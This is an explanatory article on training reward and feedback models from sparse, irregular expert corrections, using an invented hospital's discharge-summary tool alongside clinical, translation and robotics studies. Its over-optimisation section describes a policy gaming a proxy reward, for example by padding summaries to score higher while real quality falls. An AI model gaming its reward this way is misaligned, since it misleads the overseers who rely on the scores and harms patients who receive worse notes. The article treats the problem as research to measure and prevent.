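# Training reward and feedback models from sparse, irregular expert corrections

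## Expert corrections and the training loop they feed

Professionals often change a language model's draft before using it. A doctor might fix a drug dose in a clinic note, an editor might rewrite a paragraph, and an engineer might mark a line of code that will fail and explain why. A correction is a change that an expert makes, or asks for, in a model's output, including a push on a robot's arm. Developers can collect corrections and train the model on them, usually with the help of a second model that learns to judge outputs as the expert would. However, experts make few corrections and choose when to make them. Much of the research on this kind of training uses thousands of judgements or more, while a hospital department may produce a few dozen corrections in a month.

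Much of the real evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals have adopted "AI scribes", tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), eight coders reviewed the documentation of 200 encounters. Clinicians mostly changed facts, such as orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and changed language style less often (7.2%). *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025) measured the edit cost, meaning how much of an output the expert changed, for summaries of 100 hospital stays. It averaged 31.5% for the model's drafts and 44.8% for summaries that physicians had written, so a heavy edit is weak evidence that a draft was bad.

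### The models involved

The model whose outputs the experts correct is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that picks the next action; for a language model, the action is a piece of text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a policy on human judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and training the language model further by sampling outputs and rating them with the reward model.

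A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. In practice it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces a single number. Its usual training data are preference pairs: two outputs for one prompt, with a mark on the better one. Nobody has to supply a score. The scores come out of the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and ties the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B to the difference between their scores:

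P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimize the loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. The loss for a pair is large when the model scores the rejected output higher and close to zero when it scores the chosen output much higher.

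Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding ten points to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning on its own. Both outputs in a pair also answer the same prompt, so the loss never directly compares a heart patient's summary with a child's. If the first scores 7 and the second scores 4, the first isn't necessarily the better piece of work.

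Some models put their judgement into words instead. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, separates scalar reward models, which output a number, from generative ones, which write a critique, and semi-scalar ones, which do both. A feedback model is a model of the generative or semi-scalar kind, trained to write the critique or suggested change that the expert would have given. "The dose doesn't match the medication chart" is a more useful verdict than 2.3, at least for a human reader. The cost, as Wu notes, is that some learning algorithms can't use a critique until somebody has processed it further. (A team can also do without any separate judge. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used method, trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves.)

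### Once round the loop

In the running example, the policy is a tool that drafts discharge summaries for an invented hospital. These summaries record a patient's diagnosis, treatment and medication for the next doctor.

The tool writes a batch of drafts, and specialists have time to review only a few. A specialist opens drafts she happens to notice, or software queues the ones predicted to improve the model most. She then leaves each draft as it is or corrects it. For example, if a draft lists a blood thinner at 5 mg twice a day, a cardiologist who knows that the ward halved the dose changes it to 2.5 mg.

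That change now has to become a training example. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) store each case as a context, the model's draft and the user's final version. If the user changed nothing, they record an "empty edit" with an edit cost of zero. The policy can learn to imitate the final version, the final version can be the winner of a preference pair with the draft as loser, or the edit cost can act as a penalty on the draft. Misra and colleagues tested all of these on simulated users, so their experiments don't show how well any of them works with edits from real experts, who may be tired. They also point out that users edit because they need the result, whereas the annotators who compare pairs of outputs for RLHF usually do it for pay.

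Suppose the hospital's team chooses the preference pair. Before the update, the reward model scores the draft with the wrong dose at 1.2 and the cardiologist's corrected version at 0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the corrected version has a 43% chance of being better, and the loss is 0.85. If training moves the scores to 0.8 and 1.9, that probability rises to 75% and the loss falls to 0.29.

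The policy is trained last. It writes new drafts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The updated tool then goes back to the wards, the specialists open some of its drafts, and the loop starts again. But because the policy has changed, some of the old corrections concern mistakes it no longer makes.

### Over-optimisation

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, which training uses in place of the expert's judgement, and the two can differ. If the corrected summaries in the training data happen to be longer than the drafts, the reward model may learn to reward length as well as accuracy, and the policy can then raise its score by padding its summaries. Over-optimisation begins when the proxy reward keeps rising while the expert's opinion of the outputs falls.

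Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of this. Human labels for the whole curve would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the humans. They called its score the gold reward, trained other reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised against those. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling: generate n outputs and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The larger n is, the further the chosen outputs drift from what the policy would normally write. Gao and colleagues measured this drift, d, as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They found that the gold reward follows

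gold reward = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. This is an upside-down parabola. The gold reward climbs at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. The proxy's score, meanwhile, gives no sign that the peak has passed. Only the real judge can detect it, which is awkward when the real judge is a specialist with a full clinic.

How far a policy can safely be optimised against a proxy depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence from the original policy. A reward model built on few comparisons therefore supports only a little optimisation, and raising K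 beyond about log M risks a decline without adding any gain. Their judge was also a model, with 70 billion parameters.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, designed their whole training loop around this problem. They trained against the proxy until the expert's ratings began to drop, then stopped, collected fresh written feedback on the current outputs, updated the proxy and resumed training. When they skipped the updates, the model over-optimised against the proxy within a few hundred training steps, and they found this hard to reverse. Here too, the "expert" was a stronger language model.

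### Few corrections, unevenly spread

Some tasks don't need expert corrections because a program can check the outputs, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a sum with the known answer, a million times a day. Other tasks, such as writing a discharge summary, have outputs that no program can certify as right. Ye and Benton call these tasks "fuzzy" and say that expert supervision runs short on them because only a small group may be qualified to judge and because a full evaluation of each output may take too long. The policy also produces outputs faster than anyone can read them.

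Experts often leave even quick feedback requests unfinished. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians volunteered to use an AI scribe and agreed to assess 20 of its notes each. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, but the median physician assessed only 11 notes, despite regular reminders. In total, the physicians assessed 356 of the 7,545 notes the scribe drafted, or 4.7%.

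The situation is somewhat worse at the hypothetical hospital, where the tool drafts 4,000 summaries in eight weeks and one specialist in each of three departments reviews them when time allows.

| Department | Drafted | Opened | Corrected | Share of drafts opened | Share of opened drafts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 1,000 | 280 | 70 | 28% | 25% |
| Nephrology | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 10% | 40% |
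| Paediatrics | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 1% | 50% |
| All | 4,000 | 400 | 120 | 10% | 30% |

These corrections are sparse, with few in total and hardly any in some areas. Paediatrics, for example, accounts for half of the drafts but only a twelfth of the corrections. They are also irregular, arriving in bursts. The weekly counts were 60, 4, 0, 22, 0, 0, 31 and 3, so 113 of the 120 corrections came in three of the eight weeks, and three weeks had none.

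Of the other 3,880 drafts, the specialists opened 280 and changed nothing, which is a kind of approval. Nobody opened the remaining 3,600. A database that stores only changes can't tell these two groups apart, so unread drafts can be mistaken for approved ones. The specialists also chose which drafts to open, which biases the data further.

Feedback is similarly sparse and uneven in real deployments. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied a scribe in a large American hospital system. Physicians left written comments on 467 of 50,123 encounters (0.93%). Only 55 of the 470 physicians commented, and one wrote 151 of the comments. Dai and colleagues warn against reading silence as satisfaction, since a physician may fix an error without reporting it. At another academic medical center, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered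 Evaluation*, counted 1,196 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in 74,729 interactions (1.6%) with a language model built into the health records. Residents used the system often but hardly rated it, while nurses rated it far more readily. These comments and ratings aren't corrections, but they come from the same busy people who would supply corrections.

Edits can be much more common than comments. In the Davis pilot, physicians had to approve every note, and they left only 14.9% unedited among the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply the figure. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average, while another changed 69.3%. Where an expert must sign each output, corrections may therefore be plentiful but hard to obtain, as with the other 6,585 notes, for which the vendor had no figure. The invented hospital is a harder case because specialist review there is an extra step.

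Experiments with simulated judges suggest that 120 is too few to train a conventional reward model. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance, and going over the same data four times didn't help. Their models dated from 2022 and had at most 3 billion parameters, so the threshold may well be lower now. But Ye and Benton, using 2025 models, still started from about 3,000 graded outputs in the fine-tuning run that used the least data.

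The best evidence from real ratings that a small number can be enough comes from Unell and colleagues. They fitted a simple statistical classifier to 283 ratings, retrained it every week as more arrived, and used it to predict which queries would end in a thumbs-down. Given one query that ended in rejection and one that didn't, it ranked the rejected one as riskier about 72% of the time, well above chance. This task is easier than a reward model's, because the classifier never sees the output whose rating it predicts, and nobody trained a policy against its scores.

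## How a correction differs from a choice between two answers

Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. Each comparison was a choice between two outputs of the same model, and such a choice, or pairwise preference label, carries at most one bit of information. An expert who corrects a draft can supply much more, so a reward model might learn more from 120 corrections than from 120 choices.

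Suppose the hospital's tool writes two versions of a discharge summary, and both give the wrong dose of the blood thinner. The cardiologist can pick the better organised one, but whichever she picks, the reward model learns nothing about the dose. Pairwise labels rank outputs the policy already produces, so they can't expose a fault that all of those outputs share. If she corrects the dose instead, she creates an output the policy might never have written, and comparing it with the draft shows where the draft went wrong.

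The team can safely conclude only that her version is better than the draft, not that it is the best summary possible. She may have fixed the dose and left a clumsy paragraph alone because her next patient was waiting. Researchers have developed two formal accounts of such corrections. One treats both the change she made and the changes she could have made but didn't as evidence. In the other, researchers use only the fact that her version is better and study how fast a system can learn from that.

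### A choice among possible changes

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all human feedback as a choice from a set of options, C. Sometimes the set is explicit, as when an annotator sees two outputs on a screen. For a correction it is implicit, because nobody lists the changes that the expert might have made. Some options also have no reward of their own. The comment "shorten this" isn't a summary, so nobody can score it as one. A grounding function, ψ, therefore maps each option to the outputs it stands for. The probability that a person picks option c, given a reward function r, is then

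P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best. With two outputs in the set and β = 1, the formula turns into the Bradley–Terry model.

Jeon and colleagues describe two ways of fitting corrections into this scheme. In the first, "improvement", the set holds only the original and the improved version, so the correction is an ordinary preference pair. In the second, "corrections", the set holds every change the person could have made, so her decision not to make the others is informative.

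Suppose a draft has a wrong dose and a long-winded paragraph, and the cardiologist fixes only the dose. The team wonders whether she values accuracy alone or brevity too. It gives two points to each quality she might value and scores her four options (fixing neither flaw, only the dose, only the paragraph, or both) under each theory.

| Her option | Score if she values accuracy only | Score if she values accuracy and brevity |
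|---|---|---|
| Leave the draft alone | 0 | 0 |
| Fix the dose | 2 | 2 |
| Trim the paragraph | 0 | 2 |
| Do both | 2 | 4 |

If the team compares her version only with the draft, it learns nothing about brevity, because the probability of her choice is 88% whether she values only accuracy or brevity as well. If it considers all four options, with β = 1, the probability is 44% if she values only accuracy and about 10% if she also values brevity. A team that started with even odds should then be 81% confident that she doesn't care about brevity.

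But that confidence depends on guessing the set correctly. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes an implicit set, and that a wrong guess can lead to the wrong reward. If the cardiologist read only the medication list, trimming the paragraph was never among her options, and the 81% is an artefact. The figure also falls, to 64%, if trimming would have taken enough effort to offset two points. A team that doesn't know what its experts read or how rushed they were should probably stick to the preference pair.

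People can also choose which form of feedback to give. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person switches a robot off when she could have corrected it, which suggests that switching it off was the more suitable response. Similarly, if a cardiologist discards a draft she could have edited and dictates her own, the draft was probably beyond repair.

### Pushing a robot

Robotics researchers used this idea before anyone applied it to long documents. When someone pushes a conventional robot arm, the arm gives way, then returns to its planned path. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about what it should be doing. If a robot carries a mug too high above a table and someone presses the arm down, the robot should keep the mug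 low for the rest of the trip.

Their method has four steps. The software first spreads the push along the rest of the planned path, bending it smoothly into the path that the person presumably wants. It then adds up the features of both paths, such as their height above the table. Next it adjusts the weight of each feature:

new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the intended path − features of the planned path)

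Finally, it plans a new path with the new weights. The derivation assumes that people want the task done well while pushing as little as possible. This is another form of the effort cost in the hospital example.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people, all with technical backgrounds, who had to make a robot arm carry a cup upright, keep it close to the table or keep it away from a laptop. Participants pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time than a conventional one, and the cup's path came closer to the target. They also thought the learning robot understood them better, although they didn't find it any easier to predict. The corrections came from real people, but the conditions were easy. The researchers chose the goal, showed it to the participants and gave the robot the two features that mattered, whereas nobody can give a reward model a complete list of what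 makes a good discharge summary.

Pushes are also imprecise. Somebody who presses a robot's arm towards the table may accidentally tilt the cup it is holding, and the robot then learns that she prefers the cup tilted. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) proposes working out which single feature the person most likely meant to change and updating only that feature's weight. Edits to text have the same problem. A cardiologist who retypes a sentence to correct a dose may also shorten it without intending to show a preference for shorter sentences.

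Corrections are harder to learn from if the software has no feature for what the person cares about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that even methods that track uncertainty fail in this case, because they estimate which of their hypotheses is right but assume that one of them is. Researchers are still widening the range of signals they treat as corrective, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds changes to the robot's surroundings.

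### Coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, assume only that the user returns something better than what she received. In each round the system receives a context x, such as a patient's record, and presents an output y. The user sends back an improved output, ȳ. Each output has a utility U, its true value to the user, which the system never observes. In coactive learning the user supplies one of the two outputs being compared, whereas in dueling bandits, the closest pairwise setting, the algorithm picks both.

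To say how good the user's feedback is, Shivaswamy and Joachims compare it with the best possible output, y*. The feedback is α-informative if

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α · [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)] − ξ

Here the user's version closes a share α of the gap between the draft and the best possible output, where α is above 0 and at most 1. If the draft is worth 4, the corrected summary 7 and the best possible summary 10, the correction closes half the gap, so α is 0.5. The slack term ξ allows for corrections that close less than this share of the gap or even make the draft worse.

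The learning rule, the preference perceptron, needs neither α nor ξ. It describes each output by a list of features, φ(x, y), and scores it with a weighted sum of them. The system presents the output with the highest score, waits for the correction, and updates the weights:

w ← w + φ(x, edited) − φ(x, draft)

This is nearly the same as the robot's rule. According to Losey and colleagues, the two are identical if the person's intended path is the planned path with one point moved.

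Suppose one feature counts the medicines that a summary lists correctly and the other counts the sentences it copies from old notes. The draft's features are (2, 5). The cardiologist corrects two medicines and deletes two copied sentences, which gives (4, 3). The difference is (2, −2), so the weights move from (0, 0) to (2, −2). Both versions scored 0 before the update. After it, the draft scores 2 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −6, and the corrected version scores 2 × 4 − 2 × 3 = 2.

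A single correction can also mislead the system. For the next patient, it has two candidates, with features (3, 2) and (5, 6). It presents the first, which scores 2 against the second's −2, even though the second lists more medicines correctly. If the cardiologist then corrects two more medicines, changing the features to (5, 2), the weights become (4, −2) and the two original candidates tie at 8, so her second correction undoes some of the harm from the first.

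Shivaswamy and Joachims proved a limit on how badly this can go. They define regret as the gap in utility between the best possible output and the one that the system presented, averaged over T rounds. Their upper bound is

average regret ≤ (1 / (αT)) · Σ ξ + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

where w\* is the list of weights that describes the user's real utility, ‖w\*‖ is its length as a vector, and R is the greatest length that a feature list can have.

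The proof uses the fact that the system always presents the answer it scores highest, so its current weights never score the user's version above the draft. This keeps the length of w to at most 2R√T. Each real improvement adds to the inner product of w and w\*, which can't exceed the product of their lengths, so all the improvements together come to at most 2R‖w\*‖√T. When there is no slack, each improvement closes at least a share α of the gap, so dividing by α and by T gives the second term of the bound. The first term accounts for the slack.

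Suppose R and ‖w\*‖ both equal 1, so that utilities lie between −1 and 1, and α is 0.5. T counts every reviewed draft, including those the specialists left unchanged, so the hospital's T is 400. With no slack, the bound on average regret is 0.2. For the 20 paediatric drafts alone it is 0.89, nearly half the range of utilities, so it guarantees very little. Zero slack also assumes that all 280 unchanged drafts were already perfect. If each were 0.1 below perfect in utility, the hospital's bound would rise to 0.27.

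Halving the second term takes four times as many reviews, and no algorithm can beat this rate in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that for any coactive learning algorithm with linear utility, there are cases where average regret is of order 1/√T. In their example, every new context involves a feature that no earlier context had, so even perfect corrections don't help with the next case. A ward whose patients have little in common would come close to this. Updating less often also weakens the guarantee, because updating only after every k rounds multiplies the second term by √k.

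The theory depends on people returning better outputs than the ones they were given. To check this, Shivaswamy and Joachims reanalysed a study in which 16 undergraduates answered questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list and compared the new ranking with the old one, using relevance judgements from five assessors. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the rest were ties because nothing had moved. The feedback was mostly right, but the students had only clicked on links, which is much easier than rewriting a medical document.

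The bounds also assume that the user's utility is a weighted sum of known features, so they don't apply to a reward model that learns its own features.

### Experts who make only small improvements

An editor with ten minutes to work on an article will fix whatever bothers her most, then the next thing, and stop when the remaining faults aren't worth the trouble. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, extended the theory to experts like her. They assume that she improves an output through small operations, each of which raises its utility by at least κ, and that she stops when no available operation gains that much. The result can be far from the best possible output.

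They also measure the number of operations the expert has to perform, which is closer to what a busy expert cares about. The ordinary perceptron keeps the average per problem below 2R‖w\*‖ / (κ√T). A cost-sensitive version multiplies each update by the number of operations the expert needed, so heavily edited drafts count for more. Its bound is 4R²‖w\*‖² / (κ²T), which falls much faster and caps the total over all time. With R and ‖w\*‖ equal to 1 and κ equal to 0.1, the expert will never perform more than 400 operations. This doesn't contradict the 2012 lower bound, which concerns the quality of outputs rather than the number of operations.

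Goetschalckx and colleagues used only programs as experts, on problems that included planning routes for travelling salesmen. The cost-sensitive version usually did best when the expert had access to a feature that the learner lacked. It did worst in a noise-free version of the problem with several salesmen, possibly because it gave too much weight to the earliest and most heavily edited routes. A human editor may also make many changes to a good draft out of habit, and the cost-sensitive rule would then treat that draft as bad.

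### Marking faults against choosing a winner

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct comparison with pairwise labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote long answers to demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Four annotators read the answers in pairs, highlighted the spans of text they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list. They then chose the better answer, which is the usual A/B label. Across 277 responses, they marked 1,303 disliked spans and only 145 liked ones.

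The same Llama model then rewrote each response to address the complaints, one disliked span at a time, from left to right. Each new version and the one before it formed a preference pair, for a total of 1,303. CH-Wang and colleagues trained copies of the model on these pairs, on smaller selections of them, or on the A/B choices. Four people then judged 263 pairs of answers from the resulting models.

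The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess and put the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

| What the model learned from | Preference pairs | Elo, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (the original model) | none | 1383 |
| Imitating the final rewrites | none | 1377 |
| A/B choices | 277 | 1465 |
| Draft against first edit | 277 | 1525 |
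| Draft against final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Stepwise edits, a sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The full set of edits led the A/B choices by 169 points, which means that the judges should prefer its answers about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or 51% to 81%, so the true advantage could be negligible. In 2,898 comparisons by an automated judge built on GPT-4, the edits also led, by 253 points, with a much narrower interval of 207 to 291. A real advantage is therefore likely, at least for this model and this kind of question.

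Marking faults took annotators only 9% longer. They spent 455 seconds on a pair of responses when they marked spans and chose a winner, against 419 seconds when they only chose, presumably because both tasks consist mostly of reading. Because the longer task yields about ten preference pairs and the shorter one yields a single pair, CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that marking is more than nine times faster per pair, though they warn against simply counting pairs. Their own results support the warning. A sample of 277 stepwise pairs did almost as well as all 1,303, so the additional pairs helped very little and the benefit came from the content of the pairs.

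The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but hardly at all on exact spans. CH-Wang and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, since nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, and they might well have endorsed each other's marks. That is plausible for general questions about restaurants and news. With medical notes, a team would want to know whether two specialists disagree about a dose or only one of them noticed the problem.

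The comparison is also flawed because the models that learned from edits started from the version that had already imitated the final rewrites, whereas the A/B model started from the original. The two starting points had nearly equal ratings, 1377 and 1383, but the earlier training may still have made the later training more effective. The Llama model did all the rewriting, so the experiment tested human complaints paired with machine rewrites. CH-Wang and colleagues aren't sure whether every step of a rewrite was an improvement or whether the method would help a frontier model. The choice of training loss also mattered, since direct preference optimisation sometimes failed badly on pairs that differed so little.

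### Marking faults against fixing them

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) found in *Correct Me If You Can* that correcting a translation takes much more work than marking its errors. They hired ten native German speakers, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, to work on machine translations of English TED talks. Each participant marked the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between the two methods for a further 100. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one, and required 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking.

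Corrections were more consistent than markings. Kreutzer and colleagues compared the share of each sentence that different people had marked or changed, using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between people was 0.542 for corrections and 0.201 for markings. When the same person was given the same sentence twice, agreement was also higher for corrections (0.820) than for markings (0.522).

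However, people who can rewrite a text tend to rewrite too much of it. The participants left 26.2% of sentences untouched when marking but only 0.29% (three sentences) when correcting. Many of their changes were to translations that were already accurate and fluent. They also missed errors that read smoothly, such as the software's rendering of cadnano, the name of a program, as "Caboano". A corrected text is therefore a poor guide to which of its unchanged parts are right, which is a good reason to claim only that it is better than the draft.

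Participants had no way to mark a missing word or a wrong word order, and they asked for one. When they could choose between marking and correcting, they marked 61.9% of the time. They most often said they corrected sentences that needed insertions or reordering and marked those that only had wrong words.

Kreutzer and colleagues trained the translation model separately on about 1,000 corrections and about 1,000 markings. BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, rose from 23.9 to 24.6 with both, and human judges found about 65% of the new translations at least as good as the old in each case. When the researchers kept only a fifth of the corrections, roughly what people could have produced in the time that the markings took, BLEU reached only 24.1, which wasn't a significant gain, although two other measures still improved. So an hour of marking improved the model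 more than an hour of correcting once the team had enough annotations, which took about five and a half hours of work. The paper's conclusion that marking takes "several orders of magnitude" less effort is an exaggeration, since its own figures show a factor of five in time and about twenty in clicks and keystrokes.

The translation model was small even for its time, and today's models may respond differently. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) later applied the idea to large language models.

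### When a choice is the better instrument

Many people can recognise good work that they couldn't produce, and asking them to choose between two answers uses that skill. A magazine editor may see at once which of two opening paragraphs is better but be unable to write one that beats both. If she tries, her version may close very little of the gap, which makes α close to zero and the coactive bound useless.

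Choosing between two answers works only if the policy sometimes writes a good paragraph for the expert to choose. If every paragraph is dull in the same way, her choices can't correct the dullness. CH-Wang and colleagues compare pairwise labelling to Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing variations, and revision to Lamarck's theory, in which individuals adapt and pass on their adaptations.

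A choice may also take less effort than a correction when the fault runs through a whole document. If a report covers its points in the wrong order, changing a few words won't fix it and marking a span won't help much, but a reviewer can quickly pick a second version with a better order. The reviewer does have to read that second version, though. A physician who must check and sign one note has already done most of the work of correcting it, and a pairwise question would give her another note to read. For a paid annotator who has to read both outputs anyway, choosing adds less work than correcting.

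Choices may be especially useful late in training. In simulated environments, Jeon and colleagues found that complete demonstrations of a task were the most informative feedback at first, when the learner knew little about the reward, and that comparisons became more informative later. Demonstrations aren't corrections, so this is only suggestive. Still, an expert who no longer finds clear faults could plausibly prefer one good draft to another.

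A team can use both kinds of feedback. In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, each correction and each choice has a probability under a given reward function, and the probability of all the feedback is the product of these, if the items are independent given the reward function. Each type can have its own β, so a hurried edit can count for less than a careful choice. The hospital might let its specialists correct what they can fix quickly, and ask them to choose between two answers when they can tell that something is wrong but not how to fix it.

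The table compares the three forms of feedback. Its agreement figures come from different statistics and different tasks, so they don't form a ranking.

| | Choice between two outputs | Marked span with a comment | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the expert supplies | The better of two outputs | The place of a fault and the reason | A better version |
| Who writes the better version | The policy | A model, guided by the marks | The expert |
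| Can it expose a fault that every output shares? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the team can safely conclude | One output beats the other | The expert objects to this part | The new version beats the draft |
| Time | 419 seconds per pair of long responses (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 455 seconds per pair, including a choice (CH-Wang and colleagues) | About five times as long as marking, per sentence (Kreutzer and colleagues) |
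| Agreement between annotators | 0.47 on the winner (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Negligible on exact spans (CH-Wang and colleagues); 0.201 on the share of words marked (Kreutzer and colleagues) | 0.542 on the share of words changed (Kreutzer and colleagues) |
| Main weakness | Needs a policy that already writes good outputs | Can't easily show omissions or wrong order | Slow, and invites needless changes |

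## Turning corrections into a training signal

Misra and colleagues describe three uses of an edit: as an example to imitate, as half of a preference pair and as a cost. Each use calls for a different loss, and the resulting policies can differ a lot. In the formulas below, x is the prompt, y is the draft and y′ is the expert's edited version.

### Three losses from one edit

Imitation is the simplest. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability that the policy π gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training raises the probability of the edited text by reducing

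imitation loss = −log π(y′ | x)

This treats the edited text as the right answer, even if the expert improved the draft only slightly. Most of the loss also comes from words the expert didn't change. Suppose the edited summary has 300 tokens, and the policy gives the corrected dose a probability of 0.1 and each of the other 299 tokens a probability of 0.9. The dose accounts for only about 7% of the loss. *HyperEdit* (2025), a method for training models to edit text on instruction, adds a loss term to counter this. The term is the average loss over the inserted and replaced tokens, which software finds by aligning the original and edited texts. It ignores deletions because they leave no tokens in the edited text.

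With a preference pair, the team can fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and then train the policy on its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does both at once. It keeps the same loss but replaces the reward model's score with the change in a text's probability since training began:

r(x, y) = β log (π(y | x) / πref(y | x))

DPO loss = −log σ(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))

Here πref is a frozen copy of the original policy, and β is a constant, often 0.1. Before training, both rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the edited text's reward rises relative to the draft's.

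The third approach needs only the draft and its edit cost, c. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, measure this cost by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Misra and colleagues divide it by the length of the draft. The team trains a cost model, f, to predict the result:

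cost loss = (f(x, y) − c)²

Reinforcement learning then uses the negative of the predicted cost as the proxy reward, along with a penalty for drifting from the original policy. Since the cost model may be wrong about unfamiliar outputs, Misra and colleagues propose using the highest cost predicted by any model consistent with the data. They concede that this is usually impractical to compute.

The three losses also treat unchanged drafts differently. If a specialist approves a draft unchanged, the imitation loss makes the policy more likely to write it again, and the cost model gets an example with a cost of zero. The preference loss compares the text with itself and stays at 0.69 whatever the policy does, so the policy learns nothing from that draft. The imitation and cost losses can use all 400 drafts that the hospital's specialists opened, but the preference loss can use only the 120 they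 corrected.

### A theory of how people edit

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which describes a judge comparing two outputs. The cardiologist received one text and wrote the other, so she never made such a comparison. Misra and colleagues justify using her edits anyway by making an assumption about how users behave.

Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user who receives y turns it into y′, and let c(x, y) be the expected edit cost of y. The ideal policy, π\*, keeps this cost low without straying too far from the original policy. It has a known form: π\*(y | x) is proportional to πref(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y)/β), where β now sets the penalty for straying. The assumption, called the balance equation, is

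q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

If the ideal policy would write the corrected summary three times as often as the draft, the user must be three times as likely to turn the draft into the corrected summary as to do the reverse.

A dataset can contain a given pair of texts for two reasons. Either the policy wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or the policy wrote y′ and the user changed it to y. The probability of the first history, given that one of them happened, is

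πref(y) q(y′ | y) / [πref(y) q(y′ | y) + πref(y′) q(y | y′)]

with x left out for brevity. The balance equation lets us replace each q with the matching π\*. Each π\* contains a πref, so every term now includes πref(y) · πref(y′), which cancels. What remains is

P(y′ preferred to y) = σ((c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) / β)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the negative edit cost divided by β as the score. Misra and colleagues omit the division by β in their printed result, but their definitions require it. If the expected cost is 0.4 for the draft and 0.1 for the edited text, and β is 0.1, the probability that the edited text is preferred is 95%. Without the division, it would be 57%.

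Real experts probably don't satisfy the balance equation. A cardiologist who always changes 5 mg to 2.5 mg and never does the reverse makes the left side infinite, while the right side is finite if the original policy could have written either text. The ideal policy also depends on the original one, so users would have to favour wordings that are already likely under the original policy. Misra and colleagues give an artificial example that fits, in which the user has a fixed probability of replacing the draft with the best response and otherwise picks a response at random.

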